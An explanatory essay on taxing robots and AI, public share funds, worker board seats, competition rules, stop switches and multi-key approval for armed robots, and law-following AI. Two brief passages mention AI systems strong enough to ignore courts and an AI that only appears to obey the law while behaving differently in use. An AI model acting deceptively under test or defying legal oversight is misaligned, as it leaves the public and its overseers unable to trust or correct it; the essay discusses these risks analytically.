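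Suppose a care assistant earns €12 an hour and an engineer earns €48. The assistant makes €480 in a forty-hour week, and the engineer could make the same in ten hours. If the government paid generous benefits to anyone earning €480, the engineer might cut her hours and collect them too. That risk limits how generous the benefits can be. If a robot tax changed their wages to €14 and €42, the engineer would need over thirteen hours to match the assistant's weekly pay, so she would be less tempted to cut her hours.

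In this model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. While firms use both robots and people for routine tasks, competition between them means that:

routine wage = cost of a robot × (1 + tax rate)

With the figures in a 2019 version of the model, a 5% tax would raise wages for routine work by 5% and lower wages for other work by about 4%. But it would also make production less efficient, so the best tax is low. Guerreiro and colleagues put it at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after, and zero once the older routine workers have retired.

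The tax falls because those older workers chose their occupations long ago and, in the model, can't change them, so protecting their pay can't lead them to choose the wrong job. Young people can still choose, and high routine wages would draw them into work that robots are about to take over. The plan has a commitment problem because each later government would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of its time. Young people who expected that would have less reason to train for other work.

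*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) reaches a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots and people divide tasks. Costinot and Werning treat a robot's effect on inequality somewhat like pollution, because a firm that buys a robot ignores the effect on other people's wages. The tax charges the firm for that effect. They measure it with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages at each level of pay. On average, 10% more robots widened the gaps between neighbouring pay levels by about 0.05%, so the tax is small.

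*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports Costinot and Werning's finding that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, or $200 to $740 on a $20,000 robot. An April 2022 draft gives 3.78% to 6.42%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both ranges are in single digits. Werning describes people who want a steep robot tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Costinot and Werning also find that the tax may need to fall as robots improve, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot then changes wages less.

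A steep robot tax can make sense if a government has no better tools. In the 2019 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robot taxes were as high as 30% when the government could use only a simple income tax with no minimum payment to everyone. But that policy was poor at both producing income and sharing it. Adding a minimum payment improved both.

These estimates rest mostly on evidence from factory robots, but modern AI also competes with office workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in mental work start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

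### If robots replace nearly everyone

A robot tax helps workers by raising their wages, so it can't help people who no longer earn wages. In the 2019 model, once robots do all routine work, the best robot tax is zero, because a tax would reduce output without reducing inequality. Former routine workers live on government payments and are better off than they would have been under the current tax system. The case for a small robot tax therefore rests on helping people through a transition, and it offers little guidance for an economy in which almost nobody works.

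Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider that economy in two stages. In the first, people do little paid work but still consume most of what machines produce. Taxes on wages then raise little, and consumption becomes the best thing to tax. For example, the government would tax a resident's bill at a care home but not the home's purchase of a robot, because taxing the robot would discourage the home from buying it and leave less output to share.

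The government could also tax economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs in order to invest. If a robot maker would invest for an 8% return but earns 30% because its customers can't switch, the government could take much of the other 22 percentage points without deterring the investment. But rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk. If nine out of ten robot start-ups fail, investors need a very high return on the one that succeeds.

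In the later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce, so a consumption tax would cover little of their output. The government would then have to tax the capital itself, taking part of it each year and leaving the rest to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the AI systems' capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, this tax would slow its growth to about 15%, and people's income from the tax would grow at the same rate. If people cared more about keeping their consumption even over time, the best tax rate could be 11%.

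This calculation assumes that the AI systems pay, but they might not if they were strong enough to ignore the courts. That is a reason to give people a stake earlier, while they can still enforce it. Korinek and Lockwood also favour early public ownership, but because it works like insurance. Shares in AI companies would pay little if the technology stalled, and a lot if it made human work unnecessary. According to the paper's page at Brookings, Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

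### What counts as a robot

A robot tax needs a legal definition of a robot, and firms would design their machines to reduce the tax. If the law used the industrial standard of at least three programmable axes, makers could sell arms with two. If it charged a fixed sum per robot, they could build one large machine instead of three small ones. A tax limited to physical machines would miss a chatbot that replaced fifty receptionists, but a tax that included software might also apply to ordinary spreadsheets.

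Guerreiro and colleagues define robots as anything that replaces routine labour and complements other labour. A tax inspector could hardly apply this definition, because the same humanoid might replace a night assistant in one care home and help one lift residents in another.

Marwala's *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (2018) concludes that taxing robots amounts to raising corporate tax. This is slightly overstated, because a corporate tax would also fall on a profitable law firm with no robots and would not fall on a robot-filled warehouse that made a loss. But Marwala is right that a tax on profits avoids having to define a robot.

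South Korea avoided having to define a robot by reducing an existing subsidy for machinery. In 2017 its government moved to cut the tax credit for investment in productivity-raising equipment by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it did not impose a tax on robots. A two-point cut would cost a firm ₩20 million on a ₩1 billion machine. This method is limited because a government can't cut a tax credit below zero.

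*Position* prefers a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, because companies already count them. But token counts are a poor measure of a model's work. One model might use ten times as many tokens as another to plan the same route down a corridor. A robot that ran its model on its own chips would also be harder to audit.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a diversified portfolio in which the state invests oil royalties (Harris Public Policy, University of Chicago). The payment is around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for the average household (Peck, 2023, *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*).

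*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, although critics of such payments expect people to stop working. The study compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have worked less, while residents' local spending of their dividends created jobs for others. Consistent with this explanation, employment responded more positively in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

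This is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't stop people from working. It is weaker evidence about a dividend large enough to live on, because few people could give up a job for $2,000 a year. Alaskans also spent the money in an economy where businesses needed workers. If robots served in the shops, the same spending would create fewer jobs.

Alaska's dividend also shows how people can depend on the state for capital income. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court upheld his decision the following year. Residents don't own shares in the fund that they could sell or take to another state.

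Norway's oil fund pays no dividend to individuals. The government may spend roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget. On $1.7 trillion, that is $51 billion a year, or around $9,000 for each Norwegian, which people receive as hospitals, pensions and lower taxes. The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegians would gain if foreign robot makers became very profitable, even if those makers put Norwegian companies out of business. But a country without Norway's oil money would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending to buy the shares.

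### What a public fund would pay

The United States shows how large a fund would have to be. In round figures for 2025, its listed companies were worth about $60 trillion and paid dividends of about 1.2% of their value. A public fund that held 10% of the shares would receive:

$60 trillion × 10% × 1.2% = $72 billion a year

That is roughly $270 for each of about 270 million adults, which is too little to live on. The sum is low partly because American companies reinvest much of their profit or use it to buy back shares, which raises the share price instead of the dividend. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year by selling some shares, each adult would get about $1,100. But the fund would keep its value only if its shares returned 5% a year above inflation.

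Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make AI companies, including makers of advanced robots, issue new shares until the government owned half of each company. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly gross receipts. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders claims that it could be worth $7 trillion, which would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $1,000 a year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the $7 trillion figure relies on current valuations, which the bill would probably reduce. The article's headline wrongly describes the payment as monthly, though its text says it is yearly.

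The more serious problem is the effect on new investment. The government would also take part of any shares a company issued later, to keep its stake at half. Like the care home in the hold-up example, investors would bear the whole cost of a new factory but keep only half of the value it added, so they wouldn't build one unless it added more than twice its cost. A fund that bought shares at the market price would avoid this, but taxpayers would have to pay for them. Korinek and Lockwood see a similar trade-off in seizing existing wealth. A single unexpected tax would not discourage investment, but investors would fear that the government might impose another.

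### Proposals and laws in 2025 and 2026

Most of the American plans would tax AI companies and spend the money on jobs or training. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes two of the bills. A Russian report, iXBT's *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), describes a plan that Senator Ruben Gallego announced.

| Proposal | What the government would tax | What the money would pay for |
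|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Use of AI, digital advertising revenue (5%) and excess profits (50%) | Retraining, among other things |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues | Tokens, at a rate that rises with unemployment | Jobs to offset layoffs |
| Senator Ruben Gallego's plan | Robots, data-centre revenue (10%) and possibly tokens | Public works |

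Senator Brian Schatz was also preparing a tax on AI companies' revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Tax Coming?* In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from customers' use of AI models.

Kelly's tax on excess profits comes closest to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend, provided that officials can tell excess profits from a reward for risk. Gallego's tax on data centres is riskier because it applies to revenue. A data centre with revenue of 100 and costs of 85 would owe 10, or two thirds of its profit, unless it could raise its prices. According to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Casar defends taxing tokens because the revenue would rise with AI use and would arrive even if employers fired people before AI companies made a profit. But his tax would also fall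 on AI that businesses use in production, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt.

All these plans, including Sanders's, were still proposals in October 2026. The closest thing to universal capital that has become law is the "Trump Accounts" Congress created in July 2025, which have little to do with AI. They give $1,000 to each American child born between 2025 and 2028 and invest it in American shares. Today's workers get nothing. At 5% a year above inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned eighteen, enough to provide $120 a year. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, so the children of richer parents will probably end up with much more.

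### Whether capital would move abroad

Senate Democrats proposed a robot tax in a report published in October 2025. Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI* (2025) replies that taxed firms would lose business to foreign rivals, and that start-ups would leave for friendlier countries. This objection is stronger against a tax on robots in car factories than on robots in care homes, because a car factory can move abroad and export its cars back, while a care home has to be where its residents are.

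The size of the tax also affects whether factories would move. If the machine is only a fifth of the cost of deploying a robot, as Kelkar estimates, a 3.7% tax would add about 0.7% to the total, and few factories would move for that. A 30% tax would add 6%, which might influence where a company built its next factory.

Governments can also tax land, which can't be moved abroad, and consumption, which is taxed where the customer lives. Countries with a value-added tax charge it on imports and refund it on exports, so a car buyer pays the same tax whether robots built the car at home or abroad. Profit taxes are easier to avoid, because a robot maker can move its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use them. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which reduces the gain from shifting profits this way, though the United States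 has since won exemptions for its companies.

A public fund can own shares in foreign companies, as Norway's does. If a robot maker moved from Germany to Singapore, a German fund could keep its shares in the company. Germans would still receive part of the profits, though the fund would not bring back the factory's jobs or give Germany legal authority over the company.

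## Limiting and sharing control over robots

A German care assistant who received €500 a month from a public fund's robot shares would still have no say over where the robots pointed their cameras. The money would give her a little power, because she could more easily refuse a bad job. But it might also make her less willing to support limits on robots, since a rule that made them safer but less profitable would reduce her payment. To change who controls the robots, legislators have to change who holds the votes, the software keys or the right to give orders.

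### Worker seats on company boards

German law lets employees elect some members of large companies' supervisory boards, a system called codetermination. These boards appoint and dismiss executives and usually have to approve big investments. Employees elect a third of the board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, though the shareholders' side can break a tie. Employees in any workplace with at least five employees may also elect a works council, which shares decisions with management on matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

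Critics predicted in 1979 that worker directors would push up wages once owners had paid for new machines, so owners would stop buying them. This is the hold-up problem, with workers in the robot maker's position. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) tested the prediction using a change in German law. In August 1994 Germany abolished worker seats on the boards of new stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but existing corporations had to keep theirs. The study compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

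Worker directors raised a firm's pay by an estimated 0.4% to 2.3%, too little to distinguish from no effect, and the main comparison ruled out a rise of more than 4%. Workers' share of the firm's income did not grow, and investment did not fall. Firms with worker directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, according to a non-technical summary of the working paper by Jäger and colleagues. This is good evidence that a few worker directors do not make workers much richer or deter investors. It is less informative about large companies where employees elect half the board, because fewer than a tenth of the firms studied had more than 500 employees.

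Putting workers on boards probably has small effects because shareholders can always outvote them. A worker director would hear in advance about a plan to replace the night staff and could argue for retraining, but could not stop the plan. Similarly, Jäger and Schoefer report that worker representation slightly raised wages in Finland and had no significant effect on wage growth across 14 European countries.

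Workers' seats on a company's board also depend on how many people it employs. If a care-home company founded in 2000 cut its staff from 2,400 to 1,500, its employees would elect a third of the board instead of half. If only 400 remained, they would elect nobody, however many robots the company ran. Legislators could count robots towards the thresholds, but the remaining 400 employees would then elect board members meant to represent thousands of workers, and might not care much about the people who had lost their jobs.

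Residents would be better representatives, because automation does not reduce their number. Dutch care homes already have client councils and need their consent for some decisions. A council that could veto bedroom cameras would protect residents more than two worker directors would. The council could not give orders to the robots' maker, so the home would have to write the veto into its contract with the maker.

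### Strong buyers

Customers can limit a maker's power if they act together. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith explained how in 1952, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had expected competitors to restrain a powerful seller. Galbraith argued that in markets with only a few sellers, the restraint came mostly from customers and suppliers, whose power he called countervailing power. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers, who supplied the companies with labor, had a twelve-hour day and worked a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight. They had reason to form a union because the companies had power over them and made profits that a union could win a share of.

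Large retailers gained bargaining power over manufacturers because they could start making a product themselves, offer all their orders to one supplier in return for a lower price, or keep suppliers guessing about the next order. A thousand care homes that bought through one agency could use similar tactics to demand fixed prices for robot software for ten years. Competition authorities sometimes object to joint buying, but European guidelines treat it as low-risk if the group's share is no more than 15% both in the markets where it buys and in those where it sells.

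Galbraith accepted that countervailing power does not always appear. American house builders, for example, were too small to bargain with the firms that sold them materials. Countervailing power also fails when demand exceeds supply, because a maker with a year's waiting list does not need any particular customer. Humanoids could easily be in short supply if they become useful. Unions face a worse problem, since a strike does an employer little harm if robots can do the strikers' work. Joint buying by care homes therefore looks more promising than collective bargaining by their staff, but the homes might keep the savings instead of lowering residents' fees.

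### Competition, repair and a limit on one maker's share

Competition law bans cartels, some mergers and the abuse of a dominant position, but it does not usually punish a company for being large. Stopping a merger does not always keep a company independent. In January 2024 Amazon gave up its plan to buy iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, after the European Commission objected that Amazon could put rival robots at a disadvantage in its online shop. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan that handed it to its Chinese manufacturer.

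In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unlawfully keeping rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its policy of excluding them during the authority's own inquiry. A robot maker could exclude rivals in the same way by refusing to let its robots run other companies' software.

Interoperability rules, which make one company's products work with another's, address this directly. As in the earlier hold-up example, a household keeps more of the gain from its investments when it can switch makers cheaply. A standard charger and the right to install another company's software would both help. The repair tools in the Deere settlement are a more modest measure of this kind. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has also let users of connected machines obtain the data those machines generate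 and share it with a repair firm, though the firm may not use it to build a competing machine.

Letting others modify a robot can make it less safe. A careless mechanic might remove the limit on its grip, which would worsen the capability imbalance between the robot and a frail resident. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting owners choose only among software suppliers that have passed a safety test.

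Limiting the share of a robot fleet that any one maker can supply would protect against sudden shutdowns. Suppose a care home needs eight of its twelve robots to get everyone up in the morning. If one maker supplies all twelve, a dispute over fees can lead it to shut them all down, leaving residents in bed. With three makers supplying four each, the home would still have eight robots if any one maker withdrew.

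The limit would have to apply to each fleet, not just to the national market. AgiBot, whose latest share of world humanoid shipments is 28.8%, would comply with a 30% market cap even if it supplied every robot in some homes. The limit would also have to cover software, because robots from three brands could all fail at once if they ran the same AI model. Staff would need to learn three kinds of machine, which seems worthwhile in a hospital or a police force but not in a hotel laundry.

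### Votes, licences and stop switches for the state

A government can buy shares in a company without gaining control of it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, but promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in a robot maker could let the government veto a sale to a foreign buyer or a decision to switch off robots in hospitals.

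Licensing does not require any shares. A regulator could refuse to license robots for care homes unless independent testers had checked them and their makers gave notice of major updates. This would reduce the capability imbalance, but large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than start-ups, so licensing might leave care homes with fewer makers to choose from.

European law already requires an emergency stop on most machinery. A red button on the robot lets a night assistant stop it without giving anyone the power to stop it remotely. A switch that could stop robots nationwide would be more useful against a faulty update that had reached ten thousand of them, but a government could also use it to stop the robots that printed an opposition newspaper.

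A state that held the voting shares in robot makers, issued the licences and could switch the robots off might become the dominant controller. It already has the police and the courts, and leaving a country is harder than changing supplier. But residents can vote against a government, whereas they have no vote in a robot maker's boardroom. Public control is therefore much safer where governments that lose elections leave office. Even there, dividing that control would be wise. Norway's oil fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, which keeps it from running the companies it owns. Similarly, courts could review licence refusals, and a separate body could hold the power to switch robots off.

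### Who may order a robot to use force

In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, if one of a few senior officers authorised it. The rule would not have required a second officer to agree. The supervisors reversed the decision a week later after protests.

Requiring several approvals makes abuse harder. Suppose five officials hold keys to an armed robot. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an unlawful attack and a 90% chance of being reachable in a real emergency, whatever the others do.

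| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful attack goes ahead | Chance that enough officials are reachable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

The three-of-five rule is clearly the best of these, but only if the officials decide independently. If the president can appoint and dismiss all five, their agreement may mean little, so the five should include a judge and a member of the opposition. Stopping an attack should need only one key, because wrongly cancelling an attack usually does less harm than wrongly launching one.

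Public logs would help people discover past abuse by recording who gave each order, who approved it and what the robot did. If each entry included a code calculated from the previous entry, anyone with an earlier copy could detect a deletion. The police could delay publication to protect operations, as long as a court received the log immediately. Logs would restrain abuse only if someone were willing and able to prosecute it.

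### The talks on autonomous weapons

Armies have fewer specific rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. It need not look like a robot or use AI. The ordinary laws of war require its users to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

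In November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate an agreement on killer robots. About 100 of them wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that any one of the convention's 128 members can block a proposal. The members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

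The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Those states could write a treaty without the objectors, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. The convention also covers only armed conflict, so it would not have applied to San Francisco's police robots.

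### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could also build the restraint into the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive roles, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble. The paper is about software that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, but the idea applies equally to software that runs an armed robot.

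Human officials can be imprisoned or sued, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. An AI henchman has nothing of its own to lose. In one of the article's examples, a warden forges a doctor's note to stop the daily medicine that keeps a prisoner from going blind. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might get nothing, because the American law he would sue under applies only to a "person" and some states are immune from being sued. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's independent decision, but that would not necessarily help him against a state with that immunity.

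Makers could instead train police robots to follow a moral code, but a few companies would then decide what counts as right. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle what it means. This is their best argument, because having robots follow the law would move decisions about force from private companies to the public.

But the article acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any set of rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that a system might only appear to comply. Testers would therefore need to compare its behaviour in tests with logs of what it did in actual use.

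A more basic difficulty is who interprets the law. A robot ordered to clear a square must decide within seconds whether the order is lawful, while a court might take a year. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss having the system predict what a court would decide. That would make past judgments more important than the opinion of the president's lawyers. Prediction would be little use if two people claimed to be president and no court had ruled on a similar dispute. The robots could then stay out of the conflict, which would favour whichever side had more human soldiers, but that still seems better than letting software choose a president.

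War makes interpretation harder still, because the law requires soldiers to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians but gives no formula for it. A robot that was too permissive would kill civilians, while one that was too cautious might abandon the soldiers relying on it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that actions which are harmless when people take them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. The law may allow an officer to watch a street, but ten thousand robots that watched every street and kept every recording could all obey the same law and still leave nobody any privacy.

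The law may also be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners refused to cooperate. Law-following robots would have complied. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law is morally imperfect and should not be the only constraint on AI. Law-following robots would be a good defence against a leader who breaks the law, but a leader who controls the legislature could make an order lawful before giving it. Changing the law takes time and is hard to hide, so opponents would have some warning. Governments should also keep enough human police and soldiers that an unjust law cannot be enforced without them.

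### Who could undo these rules

None of these institutions gives robots rights, so none reduces the legal imbalance between people and robots. The proposal for law-following AI could increase it by imposing legal duties on AI systems without granting them rights. Some participants in the workshop thought a system accused of breaking the law would need at least a few rights, such as a right to appeal.

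| Institution | Imbalance it reduces | What it may worsen | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker seats | Ownership, slightly | Ownership, if staff side with shareholders against customers | Legislators, or a company that cuts its staff |
| Joint buying | Ownership | Ownership, if big buyers exploit residents | Makers that tempt members away |
| Competition and repair rules | Ownership | Capability, if someone removes safety limits | Legislators whom makers lobby |
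| Limit on one maker's share | Ownership | Capability, if staff know each machine less well | Legislators whom makers lobby |
| Public voting shares | Ownership by companies | Ownership by the state | The government that holds them |
| Licences and stop duties | Capability | Ownership, if small makers give up | The government |
| Several approvals and logs | Ownership, over armed robots | Capability, if nobody can approve a defence in time | The government they restrain |
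| Law-following AI | Ownership, over armed robots | Legal | Whoever can change the law or the software |

Robot makers cannot repeal a law, but they may be able to influence those who can. Meissner (1953), in *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a review of Galbraith's book, objected that powerful groups often try to take over the government and suppress whatever restrains them. A few rich robot companies would be well placed to try the same. Meissner concluded that countervailing power depends on a liberal democracy that protects free speech and the right to organise.

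Rules may last longer if they give people a reason to defend them. Germany used an ordinary law to abolish workers' board seats in small new corporations, but a last-minute compromise preserved the seats in existing ones, whose workers had something to lose. Similarly, residents who already had a veto over bedroom cameras would probably fight to keep it.

Rules about armed robots are the most fragile, because the government they restrain can usually change them. Putting them in a constitution that takes a two-thirds vote to amend would help. The robots' software needs similar protection. A rule that three of five officials must approve an attack is worthless if one minister can order an update that removes it, so changing the rule should require at least as many independent approvals as an attack does.
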